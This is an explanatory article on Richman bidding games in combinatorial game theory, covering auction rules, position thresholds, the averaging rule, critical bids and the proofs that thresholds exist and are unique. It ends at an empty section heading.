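# Richman bidding games: bidding for the right to move, and how the value of a position is defined

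## How is a Richman game played?

In a Richman game, two players bid before every move for the right to make it. The higher bidder pays the bid to the opponent and then moves. Players don't alternate turns, so one who can afford it may move several times in a row. The games are named after the mathematician David Richman, who proposed them in the 1980s. Their theory centres on the threshold of a position, which is the share of the money above which one player can force a win and below which the other can. The threshold also equals one player's probability of winning a version of the game in which a coin toss, instead of an auction, decides who moves.

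### The board

The two players, Blue and Red, have exactly opposed goals, so they have nothing to bargain over. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum because, if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the two results always add up to zero.

The board is a directed graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with arrows between them. Each vertex stands for a position and each arrow for a legal move. A token marks the current position, and a player moves by sliding it along one arrow to another vertex, called a successor of the first. Most board games can be represented this way. In tic-tac-toe, each vertex is an arrangement of marks on the grid, and play never returns to an earlier vertex because marks stay where they are. In a game where players push a counter left or right along a row of squares, positions can repeat, so play could in principle go on for ever.

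Blue tries to move the token to one target vertex, b, and Red tries to move it to another, r. *Richman Games* (Lazarus, Loeb and colleagues, 1996), the first published account of the theory, assumes that the graph has finitely many vertices and that a path leads from each of them to b or r. Without the second condition, the token could enter a region where neither player can win. The paper also assumes that both players may use every arrow, which makes the game symmetric. Games without this property are called partisan. Chess is partisan because White may not move Black's pieces.

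### The rules

Each player starts with some money. A round then runs as follows.

1. Each player secretly writes a bid on a card. The bid may be any real number from zero up to the amount the player holds.
2. The players turn over their cards together. The higher bidder pays the amount of the winning bid to the opponent. The lower bidder pays nothing.
3. The higher bidder moves the token to any successor of the current vertex.
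4. If the bids are equal, a coin toss decides which player counts as the higher bidder.

The game ends when the token reaches b or r, and it is a draw if the token never reaches either. Money is worthless once the game ends, so players gain nothing by having some left over. A player one move away from defeat should therefore bid everything.

*Bidding chess* (Bhat and Payne, 2009) describes a chess game in which each player has 100 chips. One player bids 19 for the first move and the other bids 24. The higher bidder gives the other player 24 chips and moves a piece, so the lower bidder enters the next auction with 124 chips and the higher bidder with 76. Bhat and Payne say that 24 was far too much to bid.

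In symbols, let Blue hold B and Red hold C before the auction, and let Blue bid x and Red bid y. The new budgets B′ and C′ are:

- if x > y, then B′ = B − x and C′ = C + x;
- if y > x, then B′ = B + y and C′ = C − y.

In both cases B′ + C′ = B + C, because money changes hands but never leaves the game. Avni and Henzinger (2020) explain in *A Survey of Bidding Games on Graphs* that the total can therefore be set to 1. Dividing every budget and bid by the same number does not change which bids a player can afford or which bid is higher, so a game with $800 against $200 is the same as one with 0.8 against 0.2. When the total is 1, a player's budget equals their budget share, the fraction of all the money that they hold. This argument requires bids that can be divided as finely as one likes. It fails for whole chips, where the number of chips in play can affect the game.

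The winner of each bid pays the opponent, who can use the money in later bids. A winning bid of 0.1 transfers 0.1 from the winner to the opponent, so the difference between their holdings changes by 0.2.

Players don't have to bid with secret cards. *Endgames in bidding chess* (2017), by Urban Larsson and Johan Wästlund, describes an open auction in which one player names a price and the other either takes that amount and lets the first player move, or pays it and moves. In theory, this is equivalent to sealed bidding in which the player who chooses wins every tie.

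### Strategies

A strategy is a complete plan for one player. *All-Pay Bidding Games on Graphs* (2019), by Guy Avni, Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Josef Tkadlec, defines it as a function that takes the history of play (every position and bid so far) and gives the player's next bid and where to move the token if that bid wins. A strategy may leave some choices to chance. For example, the player might toss a private coin to decide whether to bid high or low. A strategy that leaves nothing to chance is called a pure strategy.

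A winning strategy is one that wins whatever the opponent does. Blue must choose his bid before he sees Red's, so he needs a single plan that beats all of hers, not just a good answer to each one. The players cannot both have winning strategies, since both would have to win when the strategies were played against each other. In games with simultaneous choices, it is possible that neither player has one. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who guesses it.

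### Two moves in a row

The smallest interesting Richman game has four vertices: a start s, a halfway point m, and the targets b and r. Arrows lead from s to m and r, and from m to b and r. Blue must therefore win two auctions in a row, while Red needs to win only one. *All-Pay Bidding Games on Graphs* calls this game "win twice in a row".

Suppose Blue starts with 0.8 of the money and Red with 0.2. Blue bids 0.25, which is more than Red has, so he pays her 0.25 and slides the token to m. Blue now has 0.55 and Red 0.45. Blue then bids all 0.55, again more than Red has, so the token goes to b no matter what Red bid in either round.

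Blue has to choose his first bid carefully. If he bids less than 0.2, Red can outbid him and win at once, and a bid of exactly 0.2 risks a tie. A bid of 0.4 wins the first auction but leaves him with 0.4 against Red's 0.6, which lets Red win the second. Any bid strictly between 0.2 and 0.3 is safe. If Red bids zero in the first round, Blue could have won the move for almost nothing, but overpaying does him no harm because he still wins the game and leftover money is worthless.

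Now suppose Blue starts with 0.7 and Red with 0.3. Red bids her whole 0.3. If Blue bids less, Red moves to r and wins. If he bids 0.3 or more and gets the move, he has at most 0.4 left and Red has at least 0.6. Red then bids more than Blue's entire budget and moves the token from m to r. Blue therefore loses to correct play, even though he starts with more than twice Red's budget.

The same arithmetic gives the share of the money that Blue must exceed to be sure of winning. If Blue's share is B, Red can bid up to 1 − B in the first auction, so Blue must pay slightly more than that to be sure of the move. This leaves Blue with slightly less than 2B − 1 and Red with slightly more than 2 − 2B. Blue is sure of the second auction only if he still has more money than Red, which requires B to exceed 3/4. Henzinger, in *Bidding Games on Graphs*, states the same result as a ratio, with Blue needing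 more than three times Red's money. Kant and Larsson (2025), in *Survey on Richman bidding combinatorial games*, use the same graph with the roles exchanged, so the player who needs only one move wins with more than a quarter of the money.

If Blue has exactly 0.75, neither player has a winning strategy. Both do best to bid 0.25 in the first auction, and a coin toss breaks the tie. If Blue wins the toss, he pays Red 0.25, which leaves each player with 0.5. Both then bid everything, and a second toss decides the game. Blue needs to win both tosses, so he wins one time in four.

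By the same reasoning, to be sure of three moves in a row, Blue must still have more than 3/4 of the money after paying for the first, so 2B − 1 must exceed 3/4 and B must exceed 7/8. For n moves in a row, he needs a share above 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so each additional move halves the share that Red can hold. Bhat and Payne joke that checkmate does not worry a player with enough chips for seven moves in a row. With finely divisible money, that player would need more than 127/128 of the total to be certain of all seven.

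### Why nobody pays to avoid moving

The rules forbid negative bids, which would be offers to pay the opponent to take the move. In a symmetric game, where both players can move along the same arrows, nobody would want to make one. If Blue hopes that Red will move the token from v to a successor u, Blue could make that move himself if he had the turn, or choose any other successor of v. With the money unchanged, having the move is therefore never worse than leaving it to the opponent. Lazarus and colleagues remark that a player who paid the opponent to move would be paying for the chance that the opponent is negligent, when the player could make the desired move himself or herself.

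A player may still be glad to lose an auction. In the game above, if Blue starts with 0.8 and bids 0.4 for the first move, Red is glad to lose because the payment makes her the richer player. Her gain comes only from the payment, though, and she would prefer to have both the money and the move.

The argument depends on both players being able to move along the same arrows. In a partisan game, the move Blue wants may be available only to Red, so there can be positions where each player would prefer the other to move, which chess players call zugzwang. Develin and Payne (2008), in *Discrete bidding games*, note that the original theory required symmetric games to rule these positions out.

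### Sealed bids on an open board

Lazarus and colleagues begin their paper by observing that "there are two game theories". The first, the subject of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 treatise, deals with matrix games. Two players choose at the same moment, their choices determine a payment, and good play often requires concealment and randomness, as in matching pennies. The second is combinatorial game theory, which grew from work by Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy in the 1930s. John Conway greatly expanded it in the 1970s. It deals with games in which the players take turns, can see everything, and can play perfectly without randomness.

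A Richman game has an auction of the first sort and a board of the second. A player whose share of the money is on the winning side of the threshold does not need to bluff or randomise bids. In the two-move game, Blue, with 0.8, could announce before the first auction that he will bid 0.25 and move to m, and then bid 0.55 and move to b. Red could not use this information to stop him from winning. Lazarus and colleagues prove that on every finite graph, whichever player has the winning share can reveal each bid and move beforehand, concede all ties, and still win.

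### David Richman and the publication of his idea

David Ross Richman was born in 1956. He studied at Harvard and took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1980 (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *David Ross Richman*) under Elwyn Berlekamp, a leading figure in combinatorial game theory. His thesis was about matrices rather than games. In *About David Richman*, Propp (1996) describes a problem solver interested in number theory, algebra and combinatorics, whom he used to meet at an annual number theory conference in California. Richman mentioned the idea of bidding for moves to him in the mid-1980s. (*Richman Games*, which James Propp co-wrote, dates the proposal to the late 1980s.) Over the next few years Propp urged him to write it up, but Richman was busy with other mathematics.

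At the start of 1991, Richman had tenure at the University of South Carolina and was beginning his first sabbatical. He planned to spend half of it in Taiwan and half at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley. On 1 February, his flight, USAir 1493, struck a commuter plane while landing at Los Angeles. He was 34, according to *Runway Disasters* in the *Los Angeles Times*, and had a small daughter and a second child on the way.

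Propp developed the theory with Andrew Lazarus, Daniel Loeb and Daniel Ullman. Their preprint, *Richman games*, appeared in 1995. The paper was published in 1996, with a dedication to Richman, in *Games of No Chance*, a volume from the same Berkeley institute. Berlekamp also has a paper in that volume. Kant and Larsson point out that it introduces a similar auction for a different purpose, to measure how much a move is worth in a combinatorial game.

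A longer paper, *Combinatorial games under auction play*, followed in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 1999, with Walter Stromquist as a fifth author. It reviews the results for finite graphs, extends them to infinite graphs, and covers other payment rules, such as poorman bidding, in which the higher bidder pays a bank instead of the opponent.

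## What does the value of a position mean?

Every position v in a finite Richman game has a threshold, written R(v), like the 3/4 in the game where Blue must win two auctions in a row. Blue has a winning strategy if Blue's share of the money is above R(v), and Red has one if Blue's share is below it. Avni and Murra (2026), in *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity*, describe the threshold as a budget that is "both necessary and sufficient" for a player to reach the goal.

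At the target b, Blue has already won and needs no money, so the threshold R(b) is 0. At the target r, he has already lost, so R(r) is 1, a threshold that no share of the money can exceed.

If Blue's share is exactly R(v), the result can depend on how the players break ties. This matters little when bids can be any real number. *Endgames in bidding chess* points out that even the right to win every tie is then worth less than any positive sum of money.

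### Enough money and the least that is enough

A budget can be enough to win and still be above the threshold. Avni and Henzinger give an example on a row of four squares labeled r, s, m and b. The token starts on s, and whoever wins an auction moves it one square to the left or right. With more than 3/4 of the money, Blue can win two auctions in a row and reach b, as in the earlier game. But he can win with less, because if he loses the auction at m, the token only goes back to s and Red has paid him for the move.

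Suppose the players have $300 between them and Blue has $210 of it, a share of 0.7. At s he bids $100, which is more than Red's $90, and moves to m, where he bids his remaining $110. Red can stop him only by paying him at least $110, and the token then returns to s with Blue holding at least $220. If the same thing happens again, he returns to s with at least $240. That is more than 3/4 of the total, so he can now win two auctions in a row.

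Each trip to m and back at least doubles Blue's excess over $200, so any starting sum above $200 is enough for Blue to win. If Blue has less than $200, Red has more than $100 and bids all of it at s. To keep Red from reaching r, Blue must pay her at least that much, so Red has more than $200 when the token reaches m. The row is symmetric, so Red is now in the position Blue was in before, and she wins. The threshold at s is therefore 2/3 of the total money.

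Positions can repeat in a game like this, but Lazarus and colleagues prove that on a finite graph there is no range of budgets for which neither player can force a win and play goes on forever.

### The averaging rule

Suppose the token is at v and the thresholds of all its successors are known. Let u be the successor with the lowest threshold and w the one with the highest. Blue wants to move to u, where he needs the least money, and Red wants to move to w, where Blue needs the most.

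Let Blue hold B and bid x. He must be in a winning position after either result:

- If he wins the auction, he pays x and moves to u, so he needs B − x > R(u).
- If he loses, Red pays him at least x and may move to w, so he needs B + x > R(w).

The first condition puts x below B − R(u), and the second puts it above R(w) − B. There is room for a bid between these limits only if R(w) − B is less than B − R(u), which rearranges to

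B > ½ (R(u) + R(w)).

If B is below this average, Red can bid ½ (R(w) − R(u)). Should she win the auction and move to w, Blue has less than R(w). Should Blue win it, he has less than R(u) left, which is too little at any successor of v. Red therefore ends up in a winning position either way, and the threshold at v must be the average itself:

R(v) = ½ (R(u) + R(w)).

Under the averaging rule, a position's threshold is the average of the lowest and highest thresholds among its successors. If a position has three successors with thresholds 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, its own threshold is 0.5. Changing the 0.7 to 0.3 would make no difference, since neither player has a reason to move there.

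### The critical bid and the fair price

As Blue's share B falls towards the threshold, the two limits on his bid both approach ½ (R(w) − R(u)), the critical bid. This is half the gap between the highest and lowest successor thresholds because the winning bidder pays his opponent. At a price of x, Blue has B − x after winning the auction and B + x after losing it, a difference of 2x. At the critical bid, this difference equals R(w) − R(u), which is how much more money he needs at w than at u.

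If Blue's share exceeds the threshold by d, he can make any bid that differs from the critical bid by less than d and still be winning afterwards. In the game of two moves in a row, the thresholds at m and r are 1/2 and 1, so the critical bid at s is 1/4. With a share of 0.8, Blue is 0.05 above the threshold of 3/4 at s, so his safe bids lie between 0.2 and 0.3, as found earlier.

Blue can always afford the critical bid if he is above the threshold. Since R(v) lies halfway between R(u) and R(w), the critical bid can be written in two other ways:

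½ (R(w) − R(u)) = R(v) − R(u) = R(w) − R(v).

The optimal bid for the right to move from v to u is R(v) − R(u), so it is never more than R(v). Lazarus and colleagues point out that a player who cannot make this bid has already lost.

The difference R(v) − R(u) is also called the "fair price" of the move from v to u. The Richman value of a position is defined as 1 − R(v) so that this price equals a gain in value. The value is high when the position is good for Blue. When Blue moves from v to u, the value rises by R(v) − R(u), which is also what he pays if the price is the critical bid. When Red moves from v to w, the value falls by the same amount, and Blue receives that amount from Red.

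Money and position therefore trade one for one. Blue is winning when his share of the money plus the Richman value of the position is more than 1. With 0.8 at the start of the two-move game, he has 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. After paying 0.25 to reach m, he has 0.55 + 0.5, which is still 1.05. The total rises if his opponent pays more than the fair price for a move, or wins a move and wastes it.

*Endgames in bidding chess* derives the averaging rule from an open auction, in which one player names a price and the opponent takes either the money or the move. If Blue knows how much money he will need after each player's best move, he now needs the average of the two amounts, because he can then name half their difference as the price. This price is the critical bid, at which Blue doesn't mind which option the opponent takes.

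The critical bid also measures how urgent a move is. If both targets are one move away, the threshold and the critical bid are both 1/2, so a player at the threshold bids everything. If all the successors have the same threshold, the critical bid is zero and the move is worth nothing. Develin and Payne use the gap between the highest and lowest thresholds among the successors to measure how much both players want to move. In partisan games, they take the lowest threshold over one player's legal moves and the highest over the other's. The gap can then be negative, which means the position is zugzwang.

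### Working backwards from the targets

On a graph without cycles, the averaging rule gives the thresholds one at a time, beginning next to the targets. For example, a game might have four positions besides the targets b and r. A player can move from c to b or r; from d to b or c; from e to c, d or r; and from the starting position f to d or e.

Both successors of c are targets, so we compute its threshold first. We then use c's threshold to compute d's, use both to compute e's, and compute f's last.

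| Position | Successors | Lowest successor threshold | Highest successor threshold | Threshold | Critical bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | b, r | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| d | b, c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| e | c, d, r | 1/4 | 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| f | d, e | 1/4 | 5/8 | 7/16 | 3/16 |

Blue can also use the table to decide how to play. Suppose there is $1,000 in the game and he starts with $450. He needs more than 7/16 of the total, or $437.50, so he has $12.50 to spare. He bids $187.50, the critical bid at f.

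If Blue wins, he moves to d with $262.50, where he needs $250. If Red wins by matching his bid and winning the toss, she moves to e, where he has $637.50 and needs $625. The critical bid at e is $375. Red has only $362.50, so she can't stop Blue from moving to d, again with $262.50. At d he bids $250. If he wins, he moves to b. If he loses, he has at least $512.50 at c, which is more than half the money and enough to win the last auction. As long as both players use the best moves and pay critical bids, Blue always has $12.50 more than he needs.

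The same method works on real games in which positions never repeat, although these have many more positions. According to Kant and Larsson, Theodore Hwa found that a tic-tac-toe player needs more than 133/256 of the money to force a win from the empty grid. This is slightly more than half because the opponent can also avoid losing by drawing.

If the graph has cycles, there may be no position to start the calculation from. On the row r, s, m, b, the thresholds at s and m depend on each other. The averaging rule gives two equations, R(s) = ½ (1 + R(m)) and R(m) = ½ R(s), and solving them gives R(s) = 2/3 and R(m) = 1/3. On larger graphs it is harder to tell which successors belong in the equations.

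### A bet on the World Series

The mathematician Noam Elkies pointed out to Lazarus and colleagues that the same numbers solve a problem about betting. In baseball's World Series, two teams play until one has won four games. Suppose a bettor has $500 and wants to end up with $1,000 if the Reds win the series and nothing if the Blues win. The bookmaker accepts only even-odds bets on single games, so the bettor must work out how much to stake on each one.

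Suppose the bettor has M dollars before a game and bets x dollars on the Reds. The bettor then has M + x if the Reds win and M − x if they lose, so M is the average of the two possible amounts and x is half the difference between them. These are the same formulas as the averaging rule and the critical bid, and the series can be solved backwards in the same way.

If the series is tied at three games each, the next game decides it. The bettor must then finish with $1,000 or nothing, so must have $500 at this point and stake all of it. If the Reds lead by three games to two, a win ends the series with $1,000 and a loss leads to the tie, where the bettor needs $500. The amount needed at 3–2 is the average of these, $750, and the stake is $250. At 3–1 it is the average of $1,000 and $750, or $875. Continuing back to the start gives the money the bettor should have at every score:

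| Games won by the Reds | Blues 0 | Blues 1 | Blues 2 | Blues 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $343.75 | $187.50 | $62.50 |
| 1 | $656.25 | $500 | $312.50 | $125 |
| 2 | $812.50 | $687.50 | $500 | $250 |
| 3 | $937.50 | $875 | $750 | $500 |

A Reds win moves the bettor down one row, and a Blues win moves the bettor one column to the right. The first stake is $656.25 minus $500, or $156.25. The second stake is the same, whoever won the first game. The third is $187.50 if each team has won one game, or $125 if one team has won both.

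Suppose the Reds lose the first two games, win the next two, lose the fifth and win the last two. The bettor's money goes from $500 to $343.75, $187.50, $312.50, $500, $250, $500 and finally $1,000. The plan works whatever the teams' chances are, because it sets how much money the bettor should have at every possible score.

Dividing the table's entries by $1,000 gives the thresholds of a Richman game in which the first player to make four moves wins. The bettor's money corresponds to the money Blue needs, even though the bettor is backing the Reds. Blue receives money when Red moves, and he needs it because his position has become worse. For example, when the Reds are one win from the series and the Blues have won no games, the bettor should have $937.50, which is 15/16 of $1,000. In the corresponding position, Blue needs more than 15/16 of the money to be sure of making four moves in a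 row.

### Why the value is not a payoff

A Richman value differs from the value of a game in much of game theory, which is the payoff a player can expect if both sides play as well as possible. At position f above, the threshold is 7/16 and the Richman value is 9/16, but 9/16 is not Blue's payoff. He wins with 0.45 of the money and loses with 0.43, and 0.9 would get him the same win as 0.45. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the payoff under best play depends on both the position and the budgets, and it jumps from −1 to +1 when Blue's share of the money passes the threshold.

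The number 9/16 is Blue's probability of winning from f in the random-turn game, where a coin toss replaces the auction. It is not the proportion of auction games he would win from f.

Thresholds are amounts of money, so it can make sense to add them up. *Generalized Bidding Games* (Asadi, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a use of this in planning a route that must meet two goals, such as visiting a red flag and a blue flag. Each goal has its own strategy and budget, and the two strategies bid against each other for control of the next step. The designer works out each threshold as if the other strategy were trying to prevent that goal, although the two are not true opponents. If the thresholds add up to less than 1, the designer can divide the money so that each strategy has more than its threshold, and the route then meets both goals.

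### Names and signs in the literature

Authors use the word "value" for opposite quantities. A position from *Endgames in bidding chess* illustrates the differences. White's rook is attacking the black king, and a player wins by capturing the other king. White bids all their money. To survive, Black must win the auction and pay the bid to White, which at least doubles White's money. Black then moves the black king next to the white one, so whoever has more money can capture the other king. White therefore needs more than 1/4 of the total money at the start to win.

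| Work | Name of the number | What it measures | Number for this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus and colleagues | Richman cost | share White needs | 1/4 |
| Lazarus and colleagues | Richman value | 1 minus the cost | 3/4 |
| Develin and Payne | Richman value | share White needs | 1/4 |
| Avni and Henzinger | threshold ratio | share White needs | 1/4 |
| *Endgames in bidding chess* | value | share Black can have while White still wins | 3/4 |

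In the table, White is the player each work treats as first. Develin and Payne use "Richman value" for what Lazarus and colleagues called the cost, so a high Richman value is bad for the first player in Develin and Payne's paper but good in Lazarus and colleagues'. Avni and Henzinger use "value" only for results of play, such as the probability of winning a random-turn game.

Exchanging the players also changes the number from R(v) to 1 − R(v). On a finite graph, Red can force a win when her share is above 1 − R(v), so a position's Richman value for Blue equals Red's threshold. Some authors use the ratio of the two budgets instead of shares of the total.

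The easiest way to identify a paper's convention is to check the value it gives to a position the first player has already won. If that value is 0, the values measure how much money the first player needs to win. If it is 1, they measure either how much money the opponent can have while the first player can still force a win, or the first player's chance of winning when coin tosses decide who moves.

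## Why does a player above the threshold always win?

The argument for the averaging rule assumed that every successor of v already has a threshold. If the token can return to an earlier position, we need to prove that exactly one set of numbers satisfies the rule everywhere, and that a player with enough money can finish the game. Lazarus and colleagues prove both for finite symmetric graphs in which a path leads from every vertex to b or r.

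### Why Blue cannot lose

Take any numbers R(v) that satisfy the averaging rule, with R(b) = 0 and R(r) = 1, and suppose Blue's share of the money at v is more than R(v). The derivation of the rule showed that if Blue makes the critical bid, his share will also be above R at the next position, whoever wins the auction. The textbook chapter *Random-turn and auctioned-turn games* concludes from this that he cannot lose. If he makes the critical bid every turn, his share stays above R at every position the token visits. The token therefore never reaches r, because R(r) = 1 and nobody can hold more than all the money. On a graph without cycles, the token must then end at b, so Blue wins.

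On a graph with cycles, these bids may not be enough to finish the game. The row of four squares r, s, m, b is an example. From here on, s is called "far" and m "near", after their distance from Blue's target:

r ← far ⇄ near → b

The thresholds are 2/3 at far and 1/3 at near, and the critical bid is 1/3 at both. Suppose the players have $300 between them, the token is on far, and Blue has 2/3 + 0.01 of the money, or $203. He bids $100, which is more than Red's $97, so he pays Red $100 and moves the token to near, leaving himself $103. He bids $100 again. Red matches it, wins the coin toss, pays him $100 and moves the token back to far. Blue has $203 again, and if Red won every tie, the players could repeat this forever.

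Blue has $3 more than he needs, but he never bids it. Avni and Henzinger therefore divide their proof into two steps. The critical bid keeps Blue from losing, and he must then use his surplus to win.

### Winning within t moves

Lazarus and colleagues handle cycles by giving Blue a deadline. Let R(v, t) be the share of the money above which Blue can force the token from v to b within t moves. With no moves left, he has won if the token is on b, and otherwise no amount of money helps, so R(b, 0) = 0 and R(v, 0) = 1 for every other position. The game ends when the token reaches b or r, so R(b, t) = 0 and R(r, t) = 1 for every t.

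From any other position, one move takes the token to a successor with t − 1 moves left. The averaging rule then gives

R(v, t) = ½ (R(u, t − 1) + R(w, t − 1)),

where u and w are the successors with the lowest and highest numbers for t − 1 moves.

The deadline removes the cycles because the number of moves left only goes down, and near with five moves left is a different situation from near with three. Develin and Payne describe the deadline as cutting the game off after a fixed number of moves and declaring a tie if nobody has won.

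On the row, the formula becomes R(far, t) = ½ (1 + R(near, t − 1)) and R(near, t) = ½ R(far, t − 1). We compute each line of the table below from the line above it.

| Moves allowed, t | R(far, t) | Excess over 2/3 | R(near, t) | Excess over 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 3/8 | 1/24 |
| 4 | 11/16 | 1/48 | 3/8 | 1/24 |
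| 5 | 11/16 | 1/48 | 11/32 | 1/96 |
| 6 | 43/64 | 1/192 | 11/32 | 1/96 |
| 7 | 43/64 | 1/192 | 43/128 | 1/384 |
| 8 | 171/256 | 1/768 | 43/128 | 1/384 |

The 3/4 for far at t = 2 is the share of the money Blue needs to win two auctions in a row. The numbers for far change only when t is even, because every route from far to b has an even number of moves. After the first line, the amount by which each number exceeds its limit shrinks to a quarter of its size every two moves, so the numbers converge to 2/3 and 1/3.

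On any finite graph, R(v, t) never rises as t grows. It cannot rise from t = 0 to t = 1, because it starts at 1 everywhere except b, where it is always 0. At each later step, R(v, t) is the average of the lowest and highest values among v's successors, so it cannot rise if none of those values rose in the step before. Since R(v, t) also never falls below 0, it converges to a limit, R(v).

These limits satisfy the averaging rule as long as every position has finitely many successors. Without that condition the rule can fail, as an example from Develin and Payne shows. Whoever moves first picks a whole number m, and Blue then wins after m moves. Blue is certain to win with any budget, so his threshold is 0. But if Red moves first, Red can pick an m larger than any given t, so R(v, t) at the start never falls below 1/2.

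Lazarus and colleagues give a second proof that a solution exists. Replacing every position's number with the average of the lowest and highest numbers among its successors is a continuous operation, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of numbers unchanged. This proof is shorter, but it doesn't provide a strategy for Blue.

### The winning strategy

Suppose Blue's share is above R(v). Since R(v, t) approaches R(v) as t grows, his share is also above R(v, t) for some t. So it is enough to prove that a player with more than R(v, t) can win within t moves.

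The claim holds for t = 0. Nobody can hold more than 1, so Blue can be above R(v, 0) only at b, where he has already won.

Now assume that the claim is true for t − 1 moves, and let Blue hold more than R(v, t) at a position that is not a target. With u and w as in the formula for R(v, t), he bids

x = ½ (R(w, t − 1) − R(u, t − 1)).

- If he wins the auction, he moves to u with more than R(v, t) − x, which equals R(u, t − 1).
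- If he loses it, he has more than R(v, t) + x, which equals R(w, t − 1). That is enough wherever Red moves.

In both cases Blue can win within the remaining t − 1 moves. He can always afford the bid, because R(v, t) − x is never negative. If w is the target r, Red cannot afford to win the auction, because that would leave Blue with more than all the money.

Blue doesn't need to win ties. If Red matches his bid and wins the toss, she pays him x, which is all the second case requires.

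Avni, Henzinger and Chonev (2017) add in *Infinite-Duration Bidding Games* that Blue can't guarantee a faster win. If t is the smallest number of moves for which his share is above R(v, t), he can force a win within t moves, but Red can keep the token away from b for t − 1 moves.

### Playing the row with $203

Blue can win with $203 using the same plan that worked with $210, bidding $100 at far and everything at near. His surplus over $200 at least doubles on each loop, from $3 to $6, $12, $24 and $48.

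With $224 he is still $1 short of the 3/4 share that lets him win two auctions in a row. After the fourth loop he has at least $248 and Red has at most $52. He needs more than $150 at near, so he should now bid less than $98 at far. For example, he can bid $60 at far and then everything at near. This plan takes at most ten moves.

The strategy from the proof is faster. To win from far within six moves, Blue needs more than 43/64 of the money, or $201.56, and he has enough. In the table below, Red matches his bid whenever she can afford to, and she wins every toss.

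| Moves left | Token on | Blue needs more than | Blue has | Red has | Blue bids | Next square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | far | $201.56 | $203.00 | $97.00 | $98.44 | near |
| 5 | near | $103.13 | $104.56 | $195.44 | $103.13 | far |
| 4 | far | $206.25 | $207.69 | $92.31 | $93.75 | near |
| 3 | near | $112.50 | $113.94 | $186.06 | $112.50 | far |
| 2 | far | $225.00 | $226.44 | $73.56 | $75.00 | near |
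| 1 | near | $150.00 | $151.44 | $148.56 | $150.00 | b |

Blue always has about $1.44 more than the deadline requires. He saves time by bidding less at far, where he only needs to bid just over Red's whole budget. If he does that and bids everything at near, each loop almost quadruples his surplus over $200. This is why the excesses in the earlier table shrink to a quarter every two moves.

The smaller the surplus, the longer the game can last. With one millionth of the money above 2/3, Blue may need 20 moves to win. For each share above the threshold, there is a limit on how many moves Blue needs, but no single limit works for all shares. *Endgames in bidding chess* describes the same effect when only the two kings are left on the board. This is a draw in ordinary chess, but in bidding chess the player with more money can force a win, however small the difference. The number of moves needed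 goes to infinity as the difference shrinks to zero.

### Red's side of the threshold

Blue wins if his share is above R(v). To show that Red wins if it is below R(v), Lazarus and colleagues repeat the calculation with a deadline for Red. They define R′(v, t) as the share below which Blue cannot stop her from reaching r within t moves. It starts at 0 everywhere except r and follows the same averaging formula. It never falls as t grows, and its limit R′(v) also satisfies the averaging rule. By the same argument as for Blue, Red has a winning strategy whenever Blue's share is below R′(v).

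For far, these numbers are 0, 1/2, 1/2, 5/8, 5/8, 21/32 and 21/32 for zero to six moves. Within six moves, Blue can therefore force a win if he has more than 43/64 of the money, and Red can force one if Blue has less than 42/64. If Blue's share is between these bounds, the winner needs more than six moves. As t grows, both bounds approach 2/3.

If the gap did not close on some other graph, R′(v) would be less than R(v). With a share between the two, each player could stop the other from winning, and the game would be a draw. The gap closes exactly when the averaging rule has only one solution, because R and R′ are both solutions and every other solution lies between them. R is the largest solution because its calculation starts from the highest possible numbers, and averaging keeps them at or above any solution. Asadi and colleagues call it the "greatest fixed-point" of the averaging operation.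 Similarly, R′ is the smallest solution.

### Paths of steepest descent

To prove that there is only one solution, Lazarus and colleagues follow the route Blue takes when he wins every auction. They call a move from v to its lowest successor an edge of steepest descent. On the row, these edges lead from far to near and from near to b.

They first show that, for any solution R, a path of steepest descent leads to b from every position z with R(z) < 1. Consider all the positions that such paths from z can reach. There are finitely many, so one of them, v, has the lowest number. Since R(v) is at most R(z), it is below 1, so v is not r. If v is b, the path exists. If not:

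1. The lowest successor of v is also in this collection, so its number cannot be below R(v). It cannot be above R(v) either, because R(v) is the average of the lowest and the highest. So the lowest equals R(v), and the highest must equal it too.
2. All successors of v therefore have the same number, and every move from v is an edge of steepest descent. This puts all of them in the collection, where they share the lowest number, so the same argument applies to their successors, and so on.
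3. Every position that the token can reach from v therefore has the number R(v), which is below 1. Since R(r) = 1, r is not one of them. A path leads from v to b or r, so it must lead to b, and every move on it is an edge of steepest descent.

Now suppose that R₁ and R₂ are two different solutions, named so that R₁ is larger somewhere. Let v be a position where R₁(v) − R₂(v) is largest, and let M be this difference. Let u₁ and w₁ be the lowest and highest successors of v under R₁, and u₂ and w₂ the lowest and highest under R₂.

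- Since R₁(u₁) ≤ R₁(u₂), we have R₁(u₁) − R₂(u₂) ≤ R₁(u₂) − R₂(u₂) ≤ M.
- Since R₂(w₂) ≥ R₂(w₁), we have R₁(w₁) − R₂(w₂) ≤ R₁(w₁) − R₂(w₁) ≤ M.

By the averaging rule, the two left-hand sides add up to 2R₁(v) − 2R₂(v), which is 2M. Each is at most M, so both equal M, and nothing in either line is smaller than M. In particular, R₁(u₂) − R₂(u₂) = M. The difference is therefore still M after one step of steepest descent under R₂, and by the same argument after every further step.

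Since R₁(v) is at most 1 and M is positive, R₂(v) is below 1. A path of steepest descent under R₂ therefore leads from v to b. But both solutions are 0 at b, so their difference there is 0, not M. This contradiction shows that there cannot be two solutions.

It follows that R′(v) = R(v) at every position, so Red wins whenever Blue's share is below R(v).

The uniqueness proof requires a finite graph because it chooses the position with the lowest number and the position with the largest difference. On an infinite graph, a path of steepest descent can go on for ever without reaching b, and R′ can be smaller than R. The earlier steps, including Blue's winning strategy above R(v), require only that each position have finitely many successors.

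### A strategy without deadlines

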